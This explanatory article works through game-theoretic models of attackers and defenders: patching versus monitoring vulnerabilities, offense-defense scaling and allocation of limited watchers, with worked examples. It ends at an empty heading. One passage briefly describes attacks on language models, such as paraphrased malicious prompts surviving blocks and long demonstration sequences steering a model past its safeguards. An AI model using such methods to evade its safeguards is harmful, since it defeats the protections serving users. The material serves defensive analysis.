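# Vulnerability discovery and limited monitoring in attacker-defender games

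## The two games: patching and monitoring vulnerabilities

An attacker-defender game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The attacker wants to get into a system, such as a computer program, an airport or a national border, and the defender wants to keep the attacker out. In one family of these games, both players search the system for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can use to get past a defence. The outcome depends on which vulnerabilities each player has found and what the defender can do about the ones it knows.

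In a patching game, the defender can close a vulnerability for good, while in a monitoring game the defender can only watch it and must keep doing so. The economist Tom Cunningham compared the two in a blog post about how AI may shift the balance between attack and defence. In his version, both sides search for "holes", his word for vulnerabilities, and the attacker scores by finding one that the defender has not dealt with. He argues that if the defender plugs every hole it finds, better searching on both sides favours the defender, because the holes eventually run out. If the defender can only watch holes and has limited attention, he expects the same improvement to favour the attacker.

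The claim about plugging depends on extra search effort turning up fewer and fewer new holes, and the claim about watching depends on the defender getting worse at watching as the number of holes grows. Cunningham does not claim to have proved either. He calls the theory "enormously loose" by the standards of economics journals, and the same post includes an unfinished draft of a model in which the players choose how hard to search.

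### The setting

The system contains N vulnerabilities. Each player has a discovery capability, which is the chance that it finds a given vulnerability with its current tools and effort. Suppose N is 10 and the vulnerabilities are numbered from 1 to 10. An attacker with a discovery capability of 40% finds four on average, for example 2, 5, 7 and 9. A defender with a discovery capability of 30% finds three on average, for example 1, 5 and 9.

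A vulnerability is usable if the attacker has found it and the defender has not closed it and is not watching it. In the patching game, the defender closes all three of the vulnerabilities it knows about, which leaves the attacker two usable ones, 2 and 7. In the monitoring game, suppose the defender has a monitoring capacity of one, meaning it can watch one vulnerability at a time. If it watches 5, the attacker has three usable vulnerabilities: 2, 7 and 9. The defender knows about 9 but can still lose through it. The defender could do worse, because it does not know which of its three the attacker has found. If it watches 1, which the attacker has not found, it blocks none of the attacker's options.

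In software, a vulnerability like 2 or 7, known to an attacker but not to those who could fix it, is called a zero-day. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model cyberattacks with zero-days as the attacker's goal. Zero-days and usable vulnerabilities are the same thing in a patching game with instant repair, but in a monitoring game a vulnerability such as number 9 can be usable without being a zero-day.

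The example also shows overlap, the extent to which the two players find the same vulnerabilities. Both find vulnerabilities 5 and 9. If they had found none in common, the defender's work would not have affected the attacker in either game.

### Why a patch lasts and a watch does not

Patching a vulnerability is like screwing a loose window shut. It takes an afternoon, and the window is still secure a year later, even when nobody is home. Monitoring is like watching the window because the landlord forbids screws. It protects the house only while someone is watching, and a second loose window on the far side of the house needs a second person.

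Police at Los Angeles International Airport are in the tenant's position. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes how the police set up checkpoints on roads leading to particular terminals and assign bomb-sniffing dogs to patrol the terminals. A checkpoint on one road does not protect the others. The police cannot close the roads because passengers have to use them, which is a common reason why a defender monitors a weak point instead of closing it.

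Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the Firefox team had identified with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Once a computer has the new version, any vulnerability that the update actually closed needs no further attention. A hospital, by contrast, might depend on an old scanner that has a known flaw and no longer receives fixes from its manufacturer. Its staff can record every connection to the scanner and investigate the unusual ones, but they have to keep doing so as new connections arrive, which leaves them less time to monitor other machines.

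"Closed for good" is still an idealisation. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, split it into the assumptions that the repair of a reported vulnerability works and that later updates preserve it. Either can fail in systems built on language models, where blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases effective and further training can weaken existing protection. In ordinary software, a patch also protects only the users who install it, as Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a model of how AI laboratories should release systems that can find vulnerabilities. In their game, a patch closes the vulnerability only gradually, because the share of protected users starts at zero when the patch ships and grows round by round. Meanwhile, the attacker can compare the patched program with the old one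 to locate the flaw.

### Terms from game theory

Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, and a thief gets in if he picks the unguarded door. A break-in scores 1 for the thief and −1 for the guard, and a failed attempt scores 0 for both. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. If he always watches the front, a thief will soon use the back, so the guard does better to choose a door by tossing a coin. A plan like this, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, is a mixed strategy. If the thief also tosses a coin, he gets in half the time, and neither can improve on that alone because both doors offer the same odds against an opponent who chooses by coin toss. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

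In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, and the other responds after seeing the commitment. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a small game to show how much a player can gain by committing first. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

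If both players move at the same time, Up gives the row player a higher payoff whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out, so he plays Left and each of them gets 1. If the row player instead commits to Down before he moves, his best reply is Right and she gets 2. She does better still by committing to a mixed strategy that plays Down slightly more than half the time, because Right remains his best reply and her average payoff is close to 2.5. A non-binding promise to play Down would achieve nothing, because he knows she would want to break it.

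Models of security usually have the defender move first, on the assumption that an attacker can study patrols before striking. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the defender decides how much to invest in discovery and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, committing first and moving at the same time lead to the same solution. The guard with two doors loses nothing by announcing that he tosses a coin, as long as he does not reveal how it landed. But real security problems are often not zero-sum, because the attacker must spend resources to mount an attack, and the attack may have propaganda value to him that does not match the defender's loss.

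The last term is the contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from the investments of both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe write it as

E[S] = F(A, D)

where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the expected value of S, some measure of the attack's success. A simple version sets the attacker's chance of winning at A/(A + D), so that an investment of 3 against 1 wins three times in four. Investment need not mean money. It can also mean capability, and on that reading a better search tool in the hands of both players raises both A and D, even if neither spends a penny more.

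### What "favours the attacker" can mean

The formula does not specify what S should measure, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say there will typically be more than one plausible measure. Three matter for these games: the number of usable vulnerabilities, the chance that a single attack succeeds, and the expected loss to the defender. These may not rise and fall together. The invented figures below describe one company before and after both sides get a better search tool. The attacker does not know which vulnerabilities the company has dealt with, so for each attack it picks one at random from those it has found.

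| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities the attacker has found | 4 | 9 |
| Of these, closed or under watch | 2 | 6 |
| Usable vulnerabilities | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that one attack succeeds | 50% | 33% |
| Average loss from a successful attack | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Expected loss per attack | $45,000 | $60,000 |

Whether the tool has favoured the attacker depends on the measure. The attacker has more usable vulnerabilities than before and does more damage per attempt, but a smaller share of its attempts succeed. The success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker that could tell which vulnerabilities were still usable would pick one of those and succeed every time in both columns.

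The models do not all measure the same thing. Garfinkel and Dafoe's cyberattack model counts zero-days. Landolt and colleagues measure damage, which shrinks as more users install the patch. Majumdar and Chavan separate the chance of a break-in from how long it lasts, and in their numerical experiments faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, count how many times attackers exploit a vulnerability before the defender finishes patching it. This is closer to a loss than to a number of vulnerabilities, since attackers can exploit one vulnerability many times if it stays open for long. Two of these papers could therefore reach different conclusions about whom better discovery helps, and both could be right about their own measure.

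It matters just as much whose searching has improved. If only the attacker gets a better tool in a zero-sum game, it can hardly be worse off, since it could leave the tool unused. Cunningham's two claims are about an improvement on both sides, where the effect is much less obvious. In the simple formula A/(A + D), doubling both investments doesn't change the odds, so 6 against 2 wins three times in four, just as 3 against 1 does. In other contests, the level of investment matters as well as the ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a wall along a border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as effective. They apply this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, and find it plausible that the German invasion would have gone notably better for the defence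 if both sides had had double the resources.

Landolt and colleagues build the distinction into their game. A laboratory can release a new AI model to everyone at once, which raises both players' capability together, or it can give the defender early access, which opens a gap between them. In their results, the defender's welfare depends on the gap and not on the shared level. This finding depends heavily on their assumption that a defender has more steps to complete than an attacker, since it must test its patch, ship it and wait for users to install it.

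"Equal improvement" is ambiguous. If the attacker's discovery capability rises from 10% to 20% and the defender's from 40% to 80%, both have doubled, but the defender has gained forty percentage points and the attacker ten. A single AI model given to both sides may also speed up some tasks more than others. Landolt and colleagues therefore use separate rates for finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit, working backwards from a patch, writing a patch and testing it. Anyone who claims that better discovery helps one side should specify which of these rates has changed, and by how much for each player.

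There are three competing views of what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding vulnerabilities. The first is that vulnerabilities run out. A system has only so many, so a defender that keeps finding and fixing them eventually leaves the attacker with few or none. Mozilla expresses this hope when it writes, "The defects are finite". The second is that the defender's attention runs out, because a defender that can monitor vulnerabilities but not patch them will come to know of more than it can monitor. The third is that repair is the limit, because vulnerabilities the defender has found must wait to be fixed, as in the queue that Cosandal and colleagues model, and attackers can use them in the meantime.

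## The case that better discovery helps the defender

The hope that vulnerabilities will run out depends on there being a fixed number to find. If a program contains ten and nobody adds any more, better tools may help an attacker find more of the ten, but they can't create new ones.

Mozilla also argues that attackers have an advantage as long as people can find bugs that machines can't. An attacker can spend months of expensive human effort on finding a single bug, while a defender would have to pay for the same effort across its whole program. Once machines can find everything that people can, all discoveries become cheap and the attacker loses that advantage. Mozilla says it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of bugs, because Firefox has a modular design that people can reason about. That may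 be right, but the bugs one model found are weak evidence about the bugs it missed.

The argument so far concerns the end point, when the defender has found every vulnerability. Garfinkel and Dafoe also model the period before that. In their model, equal improvement by both sides helps the attacker first and the defender later.

### How the number of zero-days rises and falls

The model gives the number of zero-days an attacker can expect to acquire over some period. It depends on the attacker's search effort A, the defender's search effort D and the number of vulnerabilities N. Garfinkel and Dafoe make three assumptions:

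- The two sides' finds are independent, so the attacker is no more likely to find a vulnerability because the defender has found it.
- No new vulnerabilities appear during the period.
- Returns are linear, meaning that each extra unit of effort finds as many vulnerabilities as the one before, until they run out.

Measure effort so that one unit finds one vulnerability on average. With N = 10, an attacker with effort 4 finds four, and an attacker with effort 15 finds only ten because there are no more. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A), the smaller of the two numbers. In the same way the defender finds min(N, D), so the chance that it has missed any particular vulnerability is (N − min(N, D)) / N. Because the finds are independent, this chance applies to each of the attacker's finds, and multiplying gives the expected number of zero-days:

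E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table works this out for ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides.

| Effort on each side | Vulnerabilities the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed a given one | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same vulnerability, so nearly everything the attacker finds is a zero-day. Raising both sides' effort from 1 to 2 increases the expected number of zero-days from 0.9 to 1.6. More effort on both sides gives the attacker more finds but makes each one less likely to be a zero-day, and past the halfway point the expected number of zero-days falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern, in which growth on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender, offensive-then-defensive scaling.

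In the model, defensive searching removes more of the attacker's expected zero-days as the defender finds a larger share of the vulnerabilities. A defender that has found one vulnerability in a thousand has removed only a thousandth of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that defensive searching barely reduces the attacker's supply because the attacker is unlikely to have found the same vulnerabilities as the defender. In the model, his conclusion holds only while the defender's share is small.

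Two of the assumptions can be relaxed without losing the pattern. If returns diminish, so that each unit of effort finds a tenth of the vulnerabilities a player has not yet found, then with N = 10 the expected number of zero-days peaks at 2.5 after about seven units each. It falls to 1.1 after twenty units and 0.15 after forty, though it never quite reaches zero. If the two sides tend to find the same vulnerabilities, the defender does better still. In the extreme case, equal effort always finds identical vulnerabilities and the attacker never has a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might produce more overlap than people working ad hoc. That could offset some of the attacker's early gain, but whether real searches overlap is an empirical question.

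The assumption that no new vulnerabilities appear matters more, because without it the defender may never finish.

### Two ways to measure the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures of how easy attacking is. Success-from-a-ratio fixes how the two investments compare and gives the attacker's expected success:

F_R\*(D) = F(D/R\*, D)

Here F is the contest success function and R\* is the defender's investment divided by the attacker's. The last column of the table is success-from-a-ratio for R\* = 1. If the attacker invests twice as much as the defender, R\* is one half. The attacker then expects five zero-days when the defender's effort is 5, and still none when it is 10, because nothing is left to find.

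Ratio-for-success works the other way round. It fixes a level of success, S\*, and compares the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would get the attacker there:

R_S\*(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}

A higher ratio means an easier attack. Suppose there are again ten vulnerabilities and the attacker succeeds with one expected zero-day. Against a defender with effort 1, the attacker needs an effort of about 1.1, so the ratio is 0.9. Against effort 5, the attacker needs an effort of 2, and the ratio rises to 2.5. Against effort 9, the attacker must find all ten vulnerabilities, which takes an effort of 10, and the ratio falls back to 0.9. If the defender's effort is above 9, the attacker can't reach one expected zero-day however much it searches.

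Some earlier scholars described the balance as a single number. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote a definition by Sean Lynn-Jones under which the balance is 3:1 if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence. This implies that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. But the ratio is far from constant in the example with ten vulnerabilities, where the attacker needs more effort than the defender at the bottom of the scale, less than half as much in the middle, and more again near the top.

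### When growth ends up helping the defender

Software is only one case. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise the model to any conflict over a set of separate points where an attack might come. Each side's investment buys some coverage of these points, up to a maximum. They give four conditions that together are sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling, though not necessary:

- Local defence superiority: an attack on a point that the defender covers fully achieves almost nothing. In the software model, a vulnerability that both sides have found is not a zero-day.
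- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage of at least one point, and succeeds there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any.

With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. At the investment level where there are gaps to exploit, it has some success, which adds to its overall success. Once the defender has saturated every point, the attacker fails at all of them and so fails overall. Its overall success must therefore rise from zero and eventually fall again. The conditions do not determine where it starts to fall, or guarantee a smooth curve with a single peak.

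A ground invasion also meets these conditions. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, a border has ten points, each with room for one unit of force, and an attacker must have more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. When each side has 1 unit, 0.8 units get through according to their formula. This rises to 1.2 when each side has 2 units, falls to 0.8 at 4 units, and reaches zero at 5.

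Soldiers protect a border only while they stand on it, so this defender monitors rather than patches. It still wins because its army grows until it can hold the whole border. A defender that monitors vulnerabilities could win the same way if its monitoring capacity kept pace with the vulnerabilities it found. If that capacity is limited, the defender never reaches full coverage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use missile defence to show what happens without it. An attacker fires A missiles at a warship, which fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. Each missile faces D/A interceptors, all of which must miss, so the expected number of hits is

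E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose P is 50%, Q is 80% and the ship fires two interceptors at every missile. A quarter of the missiles survive, and four fifths of those survivors hit. Ten missiles against 20 interceptors score two hits, and 100 missiles against 200 interceptors score 20. For a fixed ratio R\* of interceptors to missiles, the number of hits is

Q × (D/R\*) × (1 − P)^R\*

which grows in a straight line with D. (The printed version leaves out the division by R\*, but the growth is still linear.) The chance that any one missile gets through has not changed. There are just more of them, and a ship cares about the number of hits.

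Missiles differ from software vulnerabilities because each new missile is another thing to stop, while an attacker who searches more is still drawing on the same ten vulnerabilities. Saturation would require something like a solid wall of interceptors around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. They think saturation is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which might hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

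### Searching and repairing in rounds

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, in which both sides apply all their effort. They suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. Majumdar and Chavan prove a result about a defender that searches over repeated rounds. They study attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, and treat each possible attack as a vulnerability.

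The theorem needs repairs to work by the next round and to last. It also needs a minimum chance, ε, of finding each open vulnerability in every round, whatever has happened before. The defender may search some parts of the system more than others, as long as no open vulnerability's chance falls below ε. If there are N vulnerabilities, then

P(at least one is still open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

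The proof starts with a single vulnerability. If it is open at the start of a round, the defender finds and repairs it with probability at least ε, so it stays open with probability at most 1 − ε. A closed vulnerability never reopens, so one that is still open after t rounds must have been missed in every round, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The rounds need not be independent, because the minimum ε holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

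The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Each of the N vulnerabilities contributes at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance that the defender has not finished by time t is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so the probability that the defender never finishes is zero.

Suppose there are 100 vulnerabilities and the defender has a 5% chance per round of finding each one that is still open. After 50 rounds, the chance that a given vulnerability is still open is at most 7.7%, but the bound on the chance that any of the 100 is still open is above one, so it is uninformative. This second bound first drops below one at round 90. By round 180 it is just under 1%, so the probability that the defender has closed all 100 is more than 99%.

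The number of vulnerabilities has surprisingly little effect on how long the defender must search. With 200 instead of 100, the defender needs 194 rounds to get the same assurance. With a million, it needs 360, only twice as many as with 100. But doubling the chance of discovery to 10% cuts the wait for 100 vulnerabilities to 88 rounds. This is a good argument for better discovery, since it suggests that the defender can overcome even a very large stock of vulnerabilities by searching better.

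But this depends on ε staying the same as N grows, and a defender with a fixed budget may have to spread its searching more thinly over a larger system. Majumdar and Chavan work through a case where each round tests one of the N vulnerabilities at random, including those already closed. Closing all of them then takes an average of N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) rounds. For 100 vulnerabilities, that is about 519 rounds: about 69 for the first 50 and 450 for the rest, including 100 for the last one.

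Repairs that fix several vulnerabilities at once can greatly shorten the time needed to repair every vulnerability. Suppose the 100 vulnerabilities fall into ten families of ten, and repairing any member fixes its whole family. The average time drops from 519 rounds to about 29. A defender of a language model probably needs such repairs. Even if every prompt were 100 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there would be 10^400 possible prompts, which is finite but far too many to work through one at a time.

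Majumdar and Chavan also relax the requirement that every repair works. If repairs succeed 80% of the time and a failed repair doesn't damage earlier ones, the 5% chance of discovery becomes a 4% chance of discovery and repair. The defender with 100 vulnerabilities then needs 226 rounds instead of 180.

Even if a particular vulnerability gets harder to find over time, the defender can still find it eventually with probability 1, provided the chance of finding it does not fall too quickly. This holds if the chance is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% probability that the defender never finds it. The outcome depends on whether the chances add up to infinity, as they do in the first sequence but not in the second. A defender that runs the same ageing scanner indefinitely could be in the second situation,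 with little chance of finding what remains.

### When new vulnerabilities keep appearing

Real systems change, which can make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of lengthening a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This allows attacks that would not have fitted before, such as a long series of demonstrations that steers the model towards behaviour its safeguards should prevent.

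Their theorem for a growing surface follows each attack separately. If attack x becomes possible in round a(x), and from then on the defender has a chance of at least ε_x of finding it in each round while it is open, then

P(x is still open at round t) ≤ (1 − ε_x)^(t − a(x))

The same argument applies if we measure time from when the attack becomes possible. The defender therefore eventually closes each attack with probability 1. It also eventually closes all attacks up to any fixed length, because there are only finitely many. However, there may never be a time when every attack is closed.

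A software company might add one vulnerability with every monthly update and fix it a month later. Each vulnerability would last only a month, but an attacker would always have one to look for, because a new one would arrive as the old one was fixed.

Better discovery still helps this kind of defender. Suppose each update adds two vulnerabilities, and between updates the company has a 5% chance of finding and fixing each open one. The number open settles at around 40, because 5% of 40 is two, the same number that each update adds. If the chance doubles to 10%, the number settles at around 20, so better discovery halves the number of open vulnerabilities but doesn't eliminate them.

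Vulnerabilities will run out only if the defender finds them faster than developers create them, and Garfinkel and Dafoe make their long-run prediction on that condition. AI could create new vulnerabilities as well as find old ones. Mozilla warns in a footnote that greater use of AI in writing software could make code too complex for people to understand, so that the complexity of bugs grows at least as fast as the ability to find them.

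### How late the advantage comes

Even if the number of vulnerabilities is fixed, the defender may have to wait a long time to benefit from better discovery. If both sides' efforts grow in proportion, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula implies that further growth starts to help the defender only when the defender has found half of all vulnerabilities, unless the attacker has already found every one. Nobody knows the total in advance, so a defender can't easily tell whether it has reached that point.

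Whether better discovery helps the defender also depends on what equal improvement means. Suppose that, out of ten vulnerabilities, the attacker has effort 1 and the defender effort 5, which gives 0.5 expected zero-days. Doubling both efforts lets the defender find everything, so the number falls to zero. Adding one unit to each instead raises it to 0.8, because the extra unit doubles the attacker's finds but increases the defender's by only a fifth.

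The wait is longer if the attacker needs only one zero-day. Suppose each side finds exactly nine of the ten vulnerabilities. The expected number of zero-days has fallen from its peak of 2.5 to 0.9, but there is a 90% chance that the attacker has found the one vulnerability the defender missed. The attacker was just as likely to have a zero-day when each side had found only one vulnerability. If each side finds 999 of 1,000 vulnerabilities, the chance is 99.9%. Measured by the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day, the defender gains almost nothing until it finds the last vulnerability.

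Defenders do better when an attack requires several vulnerabilities. If an attacker needs two of the ten, the defender wins after finding nine. Some real attacks do combine vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. Mozilla describes attackers trying to combine a bug in Firefox's page-rendering code with another in the barrier that isolates that code. Layers of defence like these may give the defender the advantage sooner by making a single remaining vulnerability less useful.

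In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, an article for a wider audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) expect a defender to eventually find every vulnerability that anyone can find, but worry that automated discovery tools could help attackers most before then. They also call AI's overall effect on the offense-defense balance highly uncertain, because it might come mainly from a new kind of weapon or tactic that no model of growing numbers would capture.

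The defender gets the later benefit only if its own effort grows too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in cybersecurity, warns that replacing human labour with AI could remove a bottleneck on attackers and lead to far more attacks. In the formula with a finite stock of ten vulnerabilities, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 9 if the attacker's effort rises from 1 to 10 while the defender's stays at 1.

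All of this also assumes that finding a vulnerability means fixing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula stops counting a vulnerability as soon as the defender discovers it, and Majumdar and Chavan's theorem assumes the repair is in place by the next round. In his blog post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Cosandal and colleagues likewise treat discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks, either of which can let attackers get ahead. A defender that has found all ten vulnerabilities but fixed only three has no zero-days left by Garfinkel and Dafoe's count. But if it can't monitor the other seven, an attacker that has also found them can exploit any of them.

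## The case that better discovery helps the attacker

The argument that better discovery helps the attacker rests on the defender's limited ability to monitor. Suppose a defender has seven unfixed vulnerabilities and can watch only one at a time. Finding an eighth gives an attacker another way in, but it doesn't let the defender watch more of them at once.

### Equal vulnerabilities and a fixed number of watchers

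Suppose both sides know about the same N vulnerabilities, and each is worth the same to the attacker. The defender has k watchers. Each watcher covers one vulnerability and never misses an attack on it. The attacker strikes once, without knowing where the watchers are. If the defender places them at random, the chance that one of them is at any given vulnerability is k/N, so the attack succeeds with probability

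1 − k/N

With one watcher, an attack succeeds 67% of the time when there are three vulnerabilities, 90% when there are ten, and 97% when there are 30.

As with the guard and the two doors, both sides do best to choose at random. If the defender watched some vulnerabilities more often than others, the attacker could pick one watched less often and succeed with probability greater than 1 − k/N.

Akrida, Deligkas and colleagues prove a more general result for computer networks in *Connected Subgraph Defense Games*. In their game, each attacker picks one node, such as a computer, and the defender scans a fixed number of nodes that must be connected to each other. In equilibrium, the defender catches each attacker with the highest probability of being scanned that it can guarantee for every node at once. If the defender can scan any k of the N nodes, this probability is k/N.

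The shape of the network can hurt the defender. Suppose the defender can scan two connected nodes out of four. If the four form a line, it can choose at random between the first two and the last two, which covers every node half the time. But if three outer nodes connect only to a central one, every scan covers the centre and just one outer node. If the defender splits its scans evenly, each outer node is covered only a third of the time, so an attack on it succeeds two times in three.

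The formula 1 − k/N covers a single attack. An attacker that can strike k + 1 different vulnerabilities at once is certain to get through at least one. Repeated attacks also work well if a failed attack does the attacker little harm. With three vulnerabilities and one watcher who moves at random between attacks, an attacker has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

The result also depends on how much the two sides' finds overlap, because N is the number of vulnerabilities that both know about. If a system has ten vulnerabilities and both sides find the easiest ones first, better tools that take each side from three finds to ten leave the defender's one watcher with ten places to cover instead of three. The attacker's chance of success rises from 67% to 90%. If their finds are independent, the chance is 90% both before and after, because there is always a one-in-ten chance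 that the watcher is at the vulnerability the attacker chooses. Better discovery still raises the average number of vulnerabilities the attacker can use from 2.7 to 9.

### Attention that weakens as it spreads

People can also divide their attention, although they then notice less. Suppose a defender splits a total amount of attention T evenly over m vulnerabilities, and detects an attack on any one of them with probability

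1 − e^(−T/m)

where e is about 2.718. This formula would hold if an analyst made T checks, on average, in the time an attack takes, at random moments and spread evenly over the vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability would get T/m checks on average, and e^(−T/m) is the chance that none of them happens during the attack.

The table sets T at 3 and compares this defender with one that has three perfect watchers.

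| Vulnerabilities | Chance of evading divided attention | Chance of evading three perfect watchers | Average catches by divided attention if the attacker tries each vulnerability once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 0% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 74% | 70% | 2.6 |
| 30 | 90% | 90% | 2.9 |

Perfect watchers do much better than the defender with divided attention when there are three vulnerabilities, but the two perform almost the same when there are 30. The defender with divided attention catches slightly more attacks as the number of vulnerabilities grows, but its average can never exceed three, and in the bottom row it misses 27. It would need ten times as much attention to bring the chance of evasion back down to 37% with 30 vulnerabilities.

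A defender's limited resource can also be delay. *Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with several routes to the same target, each blocked by controls such as firewalls and password checks. The defender chooses how long an attempt on each control takes, but the delays must add up to a fixed total. One reason for such a limit is that delays also slow down legitimate users.

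Suppose every route has one control, and each attempt to pass it succeeds half the time, so the attacker needs two attempts on average. With two routes, the defender can make each attempt take half a unit of time, so the attacker needs one unit on average. With ten routes, each attempt takes a tenth of a unit, and the attacker needs a fifth of a unit on average.

Extra routes also let the attacker try another way in after a failure. In an example from Ling and colleagues, an attacker has an 80% chance of passing one control on the first attempt but only 60% on the second, while a control on another route offers 70%. Its chance of passing a control within two attempts is 94% if it switches routes after a failure and 92% if it stays. The difference is small here, but Ling and colleagues prove that a defence designed for an attacker who always takes the best-looking next step can do arbitrarily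 worse against one who plans ahead.

### When some vulnerabilities are worth more than others

A sensible defender would watch the most valuable vulnerabilities more closely and might ignore the rest. Suppose the attacker gains v_i from attacking vulnerability i if the defender isn't watching it, and nothing otherwise. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender watches i with probability c_i, the attacker gains (1 − c_i)v_i on average from attacking it.

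The defender wants to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. Call the attacker's expected gain from that option w. A vulnerability worth less than w needs no watching, because the attacker already has something better to attack. One worth more than w needs just enough coverage to bring its average gain down to w. Setting (1 − c_i)v_i equal to w gives

c_i = max(0, 1 − w/v_i)

The coverages must add up to k, because k watchers can't provide more. If the total were less than k, the defender could use the spare attention to lower w. This condition determines w.

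Korzhyk and colleagues prove a version of this result for games in which the attacker may still gain something from attacking a watched target, and the defender's loss need not equal the attacker's gain. The defender has only one equilibrium strategy in these games, unless w exactly equals the attacker's payoff from attacking some watched target.

Suppose five vulnerabilities are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the defender has one watcher. If the defender watches only the top three, their coverages add up to 3 − w(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6), and setting this equal to 1 gives w ≈ 5.11. The top three are the right set to watch because only their values exceed 5.11.

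| Value | How often the defender watches it | Attacker's average gain from attacking it | How often the attacker chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.9% | 5.11 | 25.5% |
| 8 | 36.2% | 5.11 | 31.9% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 5.11 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 2 | 0% |

The attacker chooses the vulnerability worth 6 most often. If it attacked the top three equally often, the defender could do better by always keeping its watcher at the one worth 10. The attacker prevents this by attacking less valuable targets more often, so that the defender saves the same amount on average wherever it puts the watcher.

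Suppose both sides discover two more vulnerabilities, worth 8 and 6. The defender then has to spread one watcher over five vulnerabilities, and w rises to about 5.85. The defender watches the vulnerability worth 10 only 41% of the time, and each of those worth 6 only about 2% of the time. If the two new vulnerabilities are instead worth 4 and 2, nothing changes, because the attacker can already expect 5.11, which is more than either is worth.

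So a new vulnerability that both sides discover hurts the defender only if it is worth more than w. The damage is also limited, since w stays below 6 no matter how many vulnerabilities worth 6 the two sides add to the original five.

Minor vulnerabilities may matter if an attacker can combine them. Wang and Shroff (2019), in *Proactive Network Defense with Game Theory*, give the example of a network with 20 nodes. They value a connected network at the square of its number of nodes, so this one is worth 400. If an attack splits the network, they add up the values of the parts. Removing either one of two particular nodes leaves 19 connected nodes worth 361, a loss of 39. Removing both splits the network and reduces its value by 238. For another pair of nodes, the separate losses are larger, at 75 each, but the joint loss is smaller, at 142.

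A defender that adds up the separate losses would value the first pair at 78 and the second at 150. If it can protect only one pair at a time, it would protect the first pair 34% of the time instead of the correct 63%. It would then lose about 157 on average from an attack on the first pair, compared with 89 under the correct plan.

Two vulnerabilities worth 4 and 2 separately might be worth far more together. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of vulnerabilities, from 10 pairs among five vulnerabilities to 21 among seven.

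### Committing to random patrols

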